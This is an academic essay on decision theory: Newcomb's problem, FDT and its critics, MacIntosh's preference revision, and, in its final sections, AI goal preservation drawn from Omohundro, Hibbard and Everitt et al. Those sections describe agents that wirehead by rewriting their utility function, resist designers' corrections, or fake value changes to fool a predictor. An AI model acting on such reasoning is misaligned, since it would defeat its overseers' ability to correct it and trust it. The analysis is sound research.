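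Cooper and colleagues model a 75% accurate predictor as one that tosses a coin, guessing at random on heads and simulating the player on tails. Philosophers disagree about how likely the player should think it is that she is the simulation. The two main answers are a quarter and a third, and either is more than enough to make her one-box.

They extend this approach to a wide range of problems where other agents' behaviour depends smoothly on one's own, and find beliefs under which CDT permits the policy that would have been best in advance. CDT may permit other policies too, and in some problems where the dependence has sudden jumps, no reasonable beliefs make it permit the best one. They judge what is best in advance by an EDT-like standard, so a causal decision theorist might not aim for the same policy.

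The same reasoning could help with Retro Blackmail. Suppose the agent thinks it might be the researcher's model of its original code. If it is, accepting the patch will save the real agent the $100 million it would otherwise pay. If it isn't, and the virus is coming, the patch will cost $50 million. The agent should accept if the chance that it is the model is more than a third.

All of this depends on what the simulated player wants. She will never spend the million, so she has a reason to one-box only if she cares how much the real player gets. If she wants money for herself and thinks of the real player as someone else, she has no such reason. Saying that the player "wants only money" doesn't tell us whether she cares how much the real player gets.

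### Schwarz's criticism of FDT

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal, and published his objections in 2018. He thinks FDT's advice is often insane. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. You are certain that nothing like this will happen again. FDT tells you to refuse if the blackmailer is reliable enough at predicting what you will do, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people they expect to refuse. Schwarz says this is irrelevant, because someone *is* blackmailing you and you can't choose not to be blackmailed.

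Whether FDT recommends refusing depends on how reliable the blackmailer is. In a similar case from Yudkowsky and Soares, the demand is $1,000 and the secret would cost the victim $1,000,000. An agent who would pay always faces the demand and loses $1,000. An agent who would refuse loses $1,000,000, but only if the blackmailer wrongly expects payment. FDT therefore recommends refusing if the chance of this mistake is below one in a thousand. In Schwarz's case, where the demand is $1, the chance has to be below one in a million if ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000. A commenter called James objected that Schwarz had overlooked this. Schwarz replied that he needed only one possible blackmailer reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing. That seems right, although such a low error rate makes the case much stranger than it first sounds.

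In another reply, the LessWrong user dxu argued that the "you" in the story might be a merely hypothetical person whose behaviour the blackmailer is considering, and that you probably are one if you would refuse. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The simulation argument avoids this objection, because a simulation really exists and its choice has effects.

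Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better than those who refuse. Among people who can see a million dollars in a transparent box, those who take both boxes leave with more than those who take one. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often they get into good or bad situations. He agrees that it makes sense to count this when designing an agent for a whole lifetime, but he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well it handles a wide range of problems, however they came about. He admits that he can't prove this to someone who prefers the other test.

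In another of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born, so according to Schwarz, FDT tells him to have them. A CDT agent would stay childless and be happier.

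James objected that the father couldn't have faced the same choice unless the father's own existence also depended on the grandfather's decision, and so on for every earlier generation. Schwarz replied that the man only needs evidence that his father faced the same choice. Another commenter thought the comparison was unfair because an FDT agent, unlike a CDT agent, risks never having existed if he decides against children. But we can imagine two sons whose fathers both followed FDT and had children. If only one son follows FDT, he alone will be miserable, and he will get no benefit from his decision.

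Nobody has fully worked out how to apply FDT, so it is hard to be sure what it recommends in such cases. An FDT agent must imagine its decision procedure giving an answer that it doesn't give, which is like imagining that a sum has a different result. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption of this kind. As Schwarz points out, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but by the same logic it would also contain a million dollars, or a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical problem, since mathematicians reason about unproved claims that may turn out to be impossible. But those mathematicians don't know whether the claims are true, unlike an agent that already knows what its procedure recommends.

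Schwarz grants that people who refuse to give in to blackmail have an advantage, and that evolution might have favoured them. He attributes their refusal to different values rather than a different decision rule. A proud man might prefer a scandal that ruins both him and the blackmailer to the humiliation of paying her. When the demand is $1,000 and exposure would cost him $1,000,000, he will refuse under CDT if avoiding the humiliation is worth more than $999,000 to him. If the blackmailer knows this, she won't threaten him, and he will avoid both the payment and the scandal.

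James objected that adding things to the utility function in this way abandons the distinction between goals and strategies, and with it any standard for judging decision theories. But Schwarz brings in pride to explain how a CDT agent could do well in a world with blackmailers. A selfish man who could make himself proud before any blackmailer had heard of him would have much the same reason to do so as a CDT agent has to commit to one-boxing before the prediction. James would be right if Schwarz were using pride to improve CDT's answer in the original case, since the man in that case has no pride. Schwarz thinks CDT is already right to tell that man to pay.

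## Changing the utility function in order to satisfy it

If Schwarz's selfish man could make himself proud before any blackmailer had heard of him, he would have a selfish reason to do it. In *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (1992), the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues more generally that an agent should change her preferences when doing so would better satisfy the ones she has now, and that she should then act on the new ones. His main example is the nuclear standoff he also used against Gauthier's dispositions.

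### The deterrence dilemma

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, assumes that the nation can't safely bluff, because leaks or spies would probably expose the bluff. MacIntosh calls the case the deterrence dilemma. In his version, you run the nation and want only to minimise harm. You need to intend to retaliate in order to prevent an attack, although retaliating after one would only kill more people.

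Kavka thought it would be right to form the intention to retaliate, since it would very likely prevent the attack without hurting anyone. But he also thought that a rational and morally good person couldn't form it, and he called such a person a "captive in the prison of his own virtue". She could promise herself that she would retaliate, but she can't rationally intend to retaliate without reasons to do it. Her only reasons in favor are reasons to have the intention, and she has conclusive reasons not to act on it.

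He expected few real cases to be like this, because bluffing is usually a promising option. Lewis (1984) went further in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, saying that the paradox had nothing to do with the deterrence his country actually practised. The dilemma is still useful here because it separates the benefits of wanting something from the benefits of getting it.

### MacIntosh's argument

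MacIntosh's solution is that you should come to want to retaliate. His argument has four steps:

1. A choice is rational if it has the highest expected utility according to the preferences the agent has when she makes it.
2. In some situations, other people respond to what an agent prefers, and her present preferences would be better satisfied if she had different ones.
3. In such a situation, acquiring the different preferences has the highest expected utility according to her present ones, so it is rational to acquire them.
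4. Once she has them, they are the preferences that determine which choices are rational, so she should act on them even if this frustrates the preferences she started with.

In the deterrence dilemma, you would change your preferences so that you wanted as little harm as possible except after an attack, when you would want to retaliate. Your enemy would see this and probably leave you alone. If he attacked anyway, you would retaliate because you wanted to. You would never have to act against the preferences you had at the time, so MacIntosh can keep the ordinary theory of rational choice, which Gauthier wanted to revise.

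You have to come to want retaliation for its own sake. If you wanted it only in order to prevent an attack, you would lose interest once the attack had happened, and your enemy would know this in advance. MacIntosh therefore distinguishes an instrumental *preference*, which is wanting something because of what it leads to, from an instrumental *reason for a preference*, which is a reason to want something because of what wanting it leads to. Someone might learn to love running because people who love running stay fit. Her reason for acquiring this love was instrumental, but she now loves running itself, and she might go on loving it even if an injury meant it no longer did her any good.

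*Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (MacIntosh 1993) argues that we can rationally come to want something for its own sake because wanting it would get us something else. This is a new claim about how desires can change, unlike the familiar cases in which a student comes to want good grades because she wants to get into graduate school, or someone who likes Fellini's films comes to want to see another one. In MacIntosh's example, I have many marbles, you have none, and you want as many of mine as possible. I am tired of guarding them, so I offer you five if you come to want exactly five and would pass up chances to steal more. If you don't change, you will get none. Your desire for as many marbles as possible then gives you a reason to replace it with a desire for exactly five.

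### The toxin puzzle

Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) raises the same problem with less at stake. Someone offers you a million dollars if you intend tonight to drink a poison tomorrow that will make you sick for a while. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which depends only on tonight's intention. You would gladly be sick for a million dollars. But by tomorrow it will be settled whether you get the money, so you will have no reason to drink. If you know this tonight, it is hard to see how you can intend to drink.

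MacIntosh answers that you should come to prefer drinking the poison. You will then get the million tonight and drink the poison tomorrow because you want to.

Some people would object that nausea is unpleasant whatever we do to our preferences. MacIntosh agrees that this might be so, but denies that we must therefore prefer to avoid nausea. A religious penitent may want to feel physically wretched for its own sake, without enjoying it, because he thinks this is fitting for a sinner. Similarly, you could find tomorrow's nausea as horrible as ever and still want to go through with it.

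The toxin puzzle is easier than the deterrence dilemma in one respect. Even after drinking the toxin, you are better off by your original values than if you had never intended to drink it, whereas if deterrence fails and you retaliate, you are worse off than if you had never intended to retaliate. MacIntosh explained in 2013 that this difference led Gauthier to change his mind about threats. In Gauthier's later theory, an agent should make a commitment only if she expects that carrying it out will still leave her better off than if she had never made it. MacIntosh replied that someone who refuses to make threats for this reason accepts an almost certain disaster to avoid an unlikely one.

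### What the change is worth

To show that the change is worth making in the deterrence dilemma, MacIntosh compares two expected utilities. Retaliating would cause 50 harms, so he values refraining at 50. Acquiring the preference to retaliate has a 99% chance of saving 100 harms and a 1% chance of leading to 100 harms. In the manuscript of the paper, he gives its value as 97.9, though his figures come to 98:

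0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = 98

The slip doesn't affect the argument, but the comparison is strange. MacIntosh treats the two options as alternatives because nobody can both have the preference and refrain from acting on it. But refraining saves 50 harms only if there has been an attack, while the 98 is the preference's value before an attack.

The comparison is clearer if you count the harms you should expect *before* any attack. If retaliation causes 50 of the 100 harms, the attack itself must cause the other 50. With the new preference, you have a 1% chance of 100 harms, so you should expect 1 harm. Without it, you will never retaliate, so you should expect 50 harms times the chance of an attack. The new preference is therefore better if that chance is more than 2%. Since your enemy will probably attack unless you want to retaliate, MacIntosh is right that you should change your preference.

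### Changing as little as possible

A person who wants less harm will usually cause less harm, so in most situations she should keep that preference in order to satisfy it. MacIntosh concludes that an agent who has to change her preferences should make the smallest change that is sufficient, which he calls the "minimum mutilation". A person who hates harm should keep hating it in every case except retaliation against an attacker of the relevant kind, rather than switch to loving it.

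If you acquire a simple preference for retaliating and your enemy attacks, you will still want to retaliate even after learning that he was always going to attack, whatever you wanted, and that your preference had therefore never made anyone safer. MacIntosh therefore recommends a preference for retaliating only against attackers whom a readiness to retaliate could have deterred. An attack doesn't by itself show that your enemy couldn't have been deterred, since deterrence lowers the chance of an attack without ruling it out.

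In the toxin puzzle, you should likewise keep avoiding nausea, except for nausea you had to commit yourself to in order to get the million. MacIntosh argues that you can coherently hate one bout of nausea and want another that feels exactly the same, because the two preferences have different objects. You want nausea together with the previous night's intention and reward, but not nausea without them. You used to be indifferent to this distinction, and now you care about it. You would still treat like cases alike, because you would want to drink again if someone made you the same offer.

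### A liking for one-boxing

In 1993, MacIntosh applied the theory to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player can change her character before the prediction. He says she should come to prefer leaving the extra $1,000. He doesn't say how strong this preference should be, but we can work it out from the earlier calculations.

Suppose the player follows CDT and wants only money. If she came to value one-boxing itself at more than $1,000, she would take one box. If she can acquire this preference before a 99% accurate predictor studies her, she should pay up to $979,000 for it, the same amount she should pay to bind herself to one-boxing. Only money counts here, because she doesn't yet care about one-boxing and so has no reason to change for the satisfaction it might later give her.

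A liking worth $1,001 is enough for the standard problem, but not if the visible sum grows. If the visible box holds $10,000, she will take both boxes, the predictor will expect this, and she will average $20,000. She could avoid this by making the liking much stronger, but then it would lead her to make bad choices in other situations. The table shows her average winnings, assuming she changes before any prediction.

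| What she values | $1,000 visible, 99% accurate predictor | $10,000 visible, 99% accurate predictor | $500,000 visible, 60% accurate predictor | $1,000 visible, no predictor, other box known to be empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only money | $11,000 | $20,000 | $900,000 | $1,000 |
| Money, and one-boxing at $1,001 | $990,000 | $20,000 | $900,000 | $0 |
| Money, and one-boxing at $980,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 | $600,000 | $0 |
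| Money, and one-boxing only when wanting it pays | $990,000 | $990,000 | $900,000 | $1,000 |

The player with the $980,000 liking does well against good predictors. But she also leaves $500,000 behind when the predictor is barely better than chance, which costs her $300,000 on average. She even takes an empty box rather than an empty box and $1,000. Other changes to her utility function could be worse. If she came to hate every $1,000 she was offered, she would one-box, but she would also turn down a $1,000 pay rise.

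The last row follows MacIntosh's rule of least change. This player cares about money exactly as before, except that she prefers to leave the visible sum behind when having this preference could influence the prediction and the expected gain is greater than the sum. This is an odd thing to want for its own sake, and under Broome's principle we might doubt that anyone could rationally want it. MacIntosh can answer that the preference is rational because of what having it achieves, even if leaving the money behind has no appeal in itself.

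If the predictor examined the player on Monday and she adopted the narrow preference on Tuesday, she still takes both boxes, because her new preference couldn't have influenced the prediction. The CDT agent that rewrote its decision rule on Tuesday does the same.

### Whether the agent corrupts herself

Kavka thought that a good person who made such a change would be deliberately corrupting herself. MacIntosh distinguishes three things this could mean. She might acquire a tendency to act against her own preferences. She might add a desire to retaliate that conflicted with most of her other desires. Or she might change her beliefs or preferences so thoroughly that retaliating would be rational by her new standards, though not by her old ones.

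MacIntosh agrees that the first two would make the agent irrational, and so would changing her beliefs because doing so benefits her. Lewis had also objected to implanting a single desire that doesn't fit with the others, because acting on it wouldn't serve the agent's desires as a whole. In 1991, MacIntosh replied that the agent should avoid this conflict by revising her whole ranking, so that retaliation comes first if there has been an attack and minimising harm comes first otherwise.

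The remaining option is a thorough change of preferences. MacIntosh denies that this is a corruption, because the agent falls short only by the standard of her old preferences, which gave her reason to make the change. This argument seems inadequate. Her old preferences gave her reason to *want* to retaliate, but they never ranked retaliating above holding back. Someone might be right to take a drug that saves her life even though it damages her hearing. Similarly, Kavka could grant that the change is rational and still call it a corruption.

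Lewis imagined good people who see that only wickedly vengeful defenders can protect their country, and who therefore volunteer to become wicked. They are good at first and evil afterwards, and Lewis saw no need for a single verdict on them. He also thought it could be right to form the intention to retaliate but wrong to carry it out, because these are different acts.

In a 2013 paper, MacIntosh makes the more ambitious argument that there is no aim rational agents must always keep. Suppose that, under some theory, you must always act to advance a certain aim and must never intend to act against it. In a deterrence dilemma, you could advance the aim by visiting a hypnotist who would give you an intention to act against it. Under the theory, you must go because going advances the aim, but you must also not go because you would acquire the forbidden intention. MacIntosh's conclusion follows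 only if it is always wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. Lewis rejects this, so he can keep the aim fixed and still say that you should visit the hypnotist.

MacIntosh's conclusion doesn't apply to everyone. Kavka discusses the principle that one should preserve one's own virtue. MacIntosh says that an agent whose strongest desire is never to make her character worse isn't in a deterrence dilemma, because the change wouldn't best serve her preferences. Similarly, a player in Newcomb's problem who valued staying true to her present self at more than $979,000 should keep her values and accept a smaller prize.

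A large enough change in values might seem to replace the agent rather than corrupt her. MacIntosh imagines Christ facing the deterrence dilemma and acquiring the values of Dr Strangelove. He thinks Christ would survive the change if the new values developed rationally from the old ones, but might not if someone wiped his brain and put Strangelove's values there. Acquiring a slight fondness for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is hardly a large enough change to raise this question.

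### Where the reasons end

MacIntosh quotes another objection from Kavka's referee report on the 1992 paper. If a preference is justified only by serving an earlier one, the earlier one will need the same sort of justification, and so on. Nothing about the things we want would ever justify wanting them. Kavka asked why it should then matter to us whether we get them.

MacIntosh replies that the chain ends with preferences that don't need a justification. One child may be born with a taste for chocolate and another with a taste for something else. Both tastes are reasonable unless having a different one would satisfy them better. Neither child needs a reason to care about getting what she likes, because having a basic preference *is* caring about getting what she prefers. This is also true of preferences we acquire because they are useful. Someone who has come to want to retaliate cares about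 retaliating, even if only the desire's effect on her enemy justified acquiring it.

This shows how things could matter to us on MacIntosh's theory. But it won't satisfy someone who thinks a good reason for wanting something has to come from the thing itself. The player can explain why it was useful to start wanting to leave $1,000 behind, but not what is good about leaving it.

A value realist, who believes that some things are objectively better than others, will press this point. If preferring something is like perceiving that it is good, then acquiring a preference for retaliation because it is useful looks like believing something because someone has paid you to. MacIntosh replies that realism is controversial, and that realists face the same dilemma anyway. If preventing a war is objectively good, and wanting to retaliate is the only way to prevent it, then it is objectively good to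 want something objectively bad.

He also suggests that retaliation might become preferable because it is so good to prefer it. But the comparison with belief counts against him, because a reward for believing that it will rain is no evidence of rain. Similarly, the benefits of wanting to retaliate don't seem to show that retaliating is good. In 2013, MacIntosh gives a better answer by separating what is good from what an agent has reason to pursue. Retaliation would still be terrible, but that would no longer be a reason for this agent to hold back. Realists who think that everyone has a reason to avoid terrible acts will reject this too, but at least it doesn't require that a massacre become any better when the agent's preferences change.

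### Whether anyone can change what she wants

Most of us can't acquire a desire just by noticing that it would be useful. Kavka thought that even an ideally rational agent couldn't do this, and would have to treat herself as a mechanism that needs rewiring. MacIntosh disagrees, and holds that an ideally rational agent's preferences would change by themselves when she saw that the change would serve them, just as her beliefs change when she sees new evidence.

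Preferences are connected, so changing one may mean changing many others, but MacIntosh doesn't think this makes changing them harder. Beliefs are connected too, and when you learn that it is raining, you effortlessly stop believing that the day will be dry and that you won't need an umbrella.

The comparison with belief is less helpful than MacIntosh thinks. Evidence changes our beliefs because it bears on whether they are true. But even a perfectly rational person doesn't automatically adopt a belief because it would be useful to have, and the usefulness of having a preference looks more like the usefulness of having a belief than like evidence. MacIntosh answers that practical reasons for belief conflict with the standards of evidence, whereas preferences have no such standards to violate. If so, an agent whose preferences changed automatically wouldn't be making a mistake, but it doesn't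 follow that an agent whose preferences stayed the same would be.

In Newcomb's problem, it matters little who is right, because an agent who can't change her preferences directly may be able to arrange the change. MacIntosh mentions pills, hypnotherapy, conditioning and spending time with the right or the wrong people. If hypnosis would reliably give the player a suitable preference in time, she should buy it for anything up to $979,000. MacIntosh says that if someone faces the toxin puzzle and knows she can't change her preferences by any means, it would be irrational for her to sign a contract for a house that she could afford only with the million.

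### Whether the old preference returns

If a good predictor could foresee that the player would go back to wanting only money after the prediction, it would leave the opaque box empty. Changing back may seem right once the box is full, because she no longer needs the new preference to get it filled, and wanting only money would get her another $1,000.

MacIntosh replies that the agent no longer has the preference that would give her a reason to change back. Suppose she values one-boxing at $5,000, and someone offers her a free pill that would restore her old values. She knows that if she took it, she would take both boxes. By her present values, she would gain $1,000 and lose something worth $5,000. So she should refuse the pill and pay up to $4,000 to avoid having to take it.

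MacIntosh thinks he does better than Gauthier here. Gauthier's agent keeps her old desires, so she has a reason to go back to her old way of choosing. MacIntosh's agent has changed her desires, and with them the standard by which she would judge a change.

A newly adopted preference can change again if adopting a different one would better satisfy it. MacIntosh imagines that after an attack, a paternalist who worries about your character offers to retaliate for you, but only if you become a pacifist. Since you now want retaliation to happen, you should become a pacifist. You would make this second change to satisfy your new preference for retaliation, not because your old preference had returned.

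The stable preference that leads the predictor to put the million in the box can also preserve mistakes. The player who values one-boxing at $980,000 will do badly by her original standard when the predictor is poor or the box is visibly empty, but she won't regard these choices as mistakes. She might have a reason to weaken the preference if that would help her one-box more often, but not merely because it loses her money, which she values less than one-boxing. She should therefore get the size and conditions of a new preference right before acquiring it, since afterwards she may see nothing to correct.

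### Compared with changing the decision rule

If the player changes her values, her later choice is rational by ordinary standards. She follows CDT on both occasions. Before the prediction, she acquires a liking for one-boxing because this will cause her to have more money. When the boxes arrive, she takes one because she now prefers to. If she instead rewrote her decision rule or bound herself, CDT wouldn't count her later act as a rational choice. Changing values therefore has an advantage for anyone who accepts CDT and wants the act of one-boxing to be rational.

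Changing the rule is usually safer for her other choices. A fixed liking for one-boxing can't adjust to the visible sum or the predictor's accuracy, but an agent with a suitable rule works out what each policy is worth in each case. An FDT agent who wants only money earns as much as the player in the last row of the table, without having to anticipate any of the columns. But FDT has drawbacks too, at least for those who agree with Schwarz that a blackmail victim should pay. A liking for one-boxing doesn't affect how anyone responds to blackmail.

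The player could avoid most of the damage by acquiring the narrow preference in the last row, but what she wanted would then depend on the predictor's accuracy, the visible sum and the time of the prediction. A rewritten rule would use the same conditions to calculate its recommendation. A strict behaviourist would say that this player doesn't differ at all from one with the corresponding rule. On the mentalist view, they differ because only the player with the new rule would still like to have the $1,000 as she leaves it behind.

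MacIntosh believes that any proposal that changes how an agent deliberates but not her aims will fail, because she will want to change back. This is a good objection to a rule that she would reassess by asking what it can still do for her. It is weaker against the rule that Soares and Fallenstein describe, under which an agent always does what would have been best as judged from the moment it adopted the rule. Before the prediction, the best plan was to one-box *and* refuse any later offer to restore CDT, because a predictor who foresaw a change of mind would have left the box empty. An agent with this rule will therefore refuse the offer for the same reason that it leaves the $1,000, although it wants only money. MacIntosh can still say that the agent is choosing irrationally, since it wanted another $1,000 and could have had it. But that is the causal decision theorist's original objection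 to one-boxing, and it doesn't show that the new rule would be unstable.

No decision rule helps against the predictor that pays only people who don't care about money. By MacIntosh's argument, a player facing this predictor should stop caring about money if she can, as long as she will still have some reason to pick up the boxes.

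## Which utility function judges a proposed change

MacIntosh's agent judges a new preference by the preferences she already has, and in most situations this standard favours keeping them. For example, a stamp collector who came to want coins instead would end up with fewer stamps, so she has a reason not to change.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, applied this argument to artificial systems. An agent will want its future self to work towards its present goals, because this makes them more likely to be achieved. Almost all such systems will therefore protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it. Writers on artificial intelligence now commonly suggest that keeping one's final goals is a "convergent" goal, which *Will artificial agents pursue power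 by default?* (2025) explains as one that helps achieve a very wide range of other goals. Acquiring resources and gathering information are other examples. If goal preservation is convergent, we can expect it from a minimally rational agent without knowing what the agent ultimately wants.

In this argument, the collector stays loyal to stamps only because her loyalty gets her stamps, so the argument fails wherever keeping her values isn't the best way to serve them. Omohundro recognised some exceptions of this kind. One involves agents with values about their own values. A man who wants above all not to be greedy can't get what he wants while he stays greedy. Another involves the cost of storing a utility function. A robot at sea might have detailed preferences about deserts that take up a tenth of its memory. If it will almost certainly never leave the water, it loses almost nothing by deleting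 them, and it frees memory for something it cares about. The third involves other agents, who may treat an agent differently because of what it values.

### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a version of the claim that agents keep their values. He wanted to design agents that wouldn't deceive themselves with pleasing but false observations. An agent designed this way might still rewrite its utility function and then start deceiving itself, so he had to show that it wouldn't make that change.

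In Hibbard's model, an agent follows a policy π. At each step, given the history *h* of acts and observations, the policy selects an outward act *a* and the policy π′ that the agent will follow from the next step on, so π(*h*) = ⟨*a*, π′⟩. Hibbard's agent follows a policy π* that always selects the pair with the highest expected utility, counting both present and future utility.

His Proposition 4 is that for every history *h*, there is an act *a* such that π*(*h*) = ⟨*a*, π*⟩. In other words, the agent always chooses to keep its present policy, and with it the utility function that the policy serves. The proof has three assumptions:

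- The agent discounts future utility at a constant rate.
- The environment can't read or write the agent's program.
- The agent changes its policy only if the change is a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, the agent could do strictly better by switching from π* to another policy, π′. Because the environment can't read the agent's program, each observation is equally likely after the same act whether or not the agent switches. So if switching is better on average, π′ must do better than π* after at least one observation. But π* already selects the best available act and next policy after every history, so no policy can do better.

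Each assumption excludes a reason for changing. If the agent's discount rate varied, the agent might disagree with its later self about when to enjoy something, and so have a reason to interfere with that self even though both liked the same things. The assumption about strict improvement means that the agent stays the same when there is a tie. Hibbard thought this reasonable because modifying itself would take effort for no gain. The assumption about reading the program matters most in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may read it.

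### Three ways to value the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) does not rely on the assumption about ties, and shows that goal preservation depends on how an agent evaluates its future.

In this model of changing values, an action at time *t* is a pair (*a*ₜ, *u*ₜ₊₁), where *a*ₜ is what the agent does in the world and *u*ₜ₊₁ is the utility function it will have at the next step. To keep its values, an agent chooses *u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ. Each utility function gives every step a score between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the scores, with later steps counting less. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, each step counts 90% as much as the one before.

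Everitt and colleagues illustrate the model with an artificial agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility is the reward it receives for legal moves and for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on which of three kinds of agent it is.

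| Kind of agent | Utility function that scores each later step | Policy it expects to choose its later acts | Value of an action at time *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have after that step's action | Its present policy | E₀[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₖ₊₁(*h*ₖ)] |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Its present policy | E₀[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ)] |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Whatever policy it will have by then | E₁[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ)] |

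The sums run over every step *k* from *t* onwards, and *h*ₖ is the history of outward acts and observations up to step *k*. E₀ is the average the agent expects if it follows its present policy in all its later choices. E₁ is the average it expects when it takes into account that changing itself will change those choices.

A hedonistic agent evaluates each later step by the values it will have then, whatever they are. The term does not refer to pleasure. An ignorant agent evaluates later steps by its present values but ignores how a modification would change its behaviour. Designers who think of an agent as separate from the world it acts on will typically build an ignorant one.

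Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind. Let *u*′ be a utility function that gives everything a score of 1, and let π′ be a policy that always installs it. For a hedonistic agent, every policy π and every history *h* satisfy

*V*ᵖ(*h*) ≤ *V*ᵖ′(*h*),

where *V*ᵖ(*h*) is the value of following π after *h*, and *V*ᵖ′(*h*) is the value of following π′. No policy can beat π′, because no step can score more than 1 and every step now scores exactly that. The total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The chess agent will therefore type the command, after which it has no reason to play well. It might care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and it could then be hard to stop. It might also not care whether anyone switches it off.

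For an ignorant agent, suppose two policies are identical except that they make different modifications after some history *h*. If the policies it can adopt don't themselves respond to past modifications, it gives them the same value:

*V*ᵖ(*h*) = *V*^q(*h*),

where *p* and *q* stand for the two policies. The agent has no particular wish to change its values, but nothing holds it back either. It expects to go on playing chess as well as before, so it might type the command by accident or on a whim.

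The theorem about realistic agents is the one that supports goal preservation. Write *Q*₁ for the value of an action by the agent's original utility function, taking into account how its modified self will behave. If its original policy π₁ was optimal by this measure, then at every later time *t*,

*Q*₁(*h*, πₜ(*h*)) = *Q*₁(*h*, π₁(*h*)).

Here πₜ is the policy the agent has given itself by time *t*. The act it chooses under πₜ is exactly as good, by its original values, as the act it would have chosen under π₁. A realistic chess agent won't type the command, because it foresees that it would win fewer games once it had a perfect score.

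This improves on Hibbard's result because it covers *every* optimal policy, whereas Hibbard showed only that an agent which breaks ties in favour of staying the same won't change. But the theorem covers only what the agent does, so its utility function can still change in ways that don't affect its behaviour. The agent could halve all its scores, or the robot at sea could lose its preferences about deserts if it was certain never to reach one. Everitt and colleagues point out that a modified agent might even be disposed to act badly in situations it will never be in.

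They also admit that, because they measure performance by the original utility function, it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents perform well. The theorem adds that a realistic agent's later selves will keep performing well by that measure, but it gives us no independent reason to judge by the original values. A hedonistic agent does very well by the values it ends up with, and we can call its change a failure only if we have already decided to judge by the values it started with.

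Those starting values may be a problem for designers. If they gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they want it to acquire better values as it learns, it may modify itself so that it stops learning.

### An easily satisfied goal

The three kinds of agent choose differently in an example with invented numbers. An agent wants only money. On Tuesday it will find a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, which someone has filled with $1,000,000 or left empty after tossing a fair coin. There is no predictor. On Monday, a chemist offers the agent a free pill that would replace its desire for money with a desire to take the opaque box and nothing else.

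The new goal is very easy to satisfy. Suppose satisfying it counts the same as winning $1,001,000, the most the agent could win on Tuesday. Without the pill, the agent will take both boxes and win $501,000 on average. With the pill, it will take only the opaque box and win $500,000 on average.

| Kind of agent | Value of refusing the pill | Value of taking the pill | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 501,000 | 1,001,000 | Takes it |
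| Ignorant | 501,000 | 501,000 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 501,000 | 500,000 | Refuses it |

The hedonistic agent looks forward to being perfectly satisfied. The ignorant agent assumes that it will take both boxes even after swallowing the pill, so it doesn't notice that the pill will cost it $1,000. The realistic agent foresees this loss and refuses the pill.

### A predictor that reads values

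Now replace the coin with a 99% accurate predictor. It examines the agent's values on Monday night, after the agent has decided about the pill, and fills the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box. Everything else stays the same.

| Kind of agent | Value of refusing the pill | Value of taking the pill | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 11,000 | 1,001,000 | Takes it |
| Ignorant | 11,000 | 991,000 | Takes it |
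| Realistic | 11,000 | 990,000 | Takes it |

The realistic agent now gives up its desire for money because doing so will bring it an extra $979,000 on average. It judges the change by its current values, not its future ones, so it would still refuse the pill if the predictor had examined it on Sunday, before the offer.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because the theorem assumes modification independence: the world responds to an agent's outward acts and not to changes inside the agent. Formally, if two histories *h* and *h*′ contain the same outward acts and observations, and differ only in how the agent modified itself, the agent must expect the same things to happen next:

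ρ(*e* | *h*) = ρ(*e* | *h*′),

where ρ(*e* | *h*) is the probability of observing *e* after *h*. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption, and consider it reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. They don't apply their theorem to Newcomb's problem, so the conclusion that a value-reading predictor breaks it is an inference from their assumption.

Like Hibbard's, the proof compares an agent that modifies itself with one that performs the same outward act but doesn't modify itself. By modification independence, both agents can expect the same observations, so a modification can matter only through what the agent does next, and an agent with different values will never act better by the original ones. This argument fails in the example because the predictor makes the expected observations depend on the modification. The modified agent is likely to find a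 full box and the unmodified one an empty box, so the modified agent ends up far richer even though it chooses worse on Tuesday by its original values. Hibbard's assumption that the environment can't read the agent's program rules this out, as modification independence does.

In effect, modification independence means that an agent can always fake a change in its values. Suppose the predictor couldn't examine those values and only watched whether the agent swallowed a pill that would change them. A realistic agent with a dud that looked the same would swallow the dud, keep its desire for money and take both boxes. The fooled predictor would have put the million in the box, and the agent would leave with $1,001,000. An agent has a reason to change its values only when outcomes depend on the values themselves, or on signs of them that it can't fake.

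Omohundro's first two exceptions also fall outside the theorem. Modification independence applies to utility functions as well as beliefs, so it excludes the man who wants not to be greedy, because he cares about a change inside himself. The robot at sea gains memory by deleting preferences. In both cases, changing the agent's values does something besides change its later choices.

An agent's utility function could also penalise self-modification. Everitt and colleagues consider such a penalty unnecessary, and point out that it might prevent harmless improvements such as faster computation. It is unnecessary as long as modification independence holds. But when a predictor reads the agent's values, a penalty worth more than $979,000 would lead the agent to keep those values instead of taking the pill.

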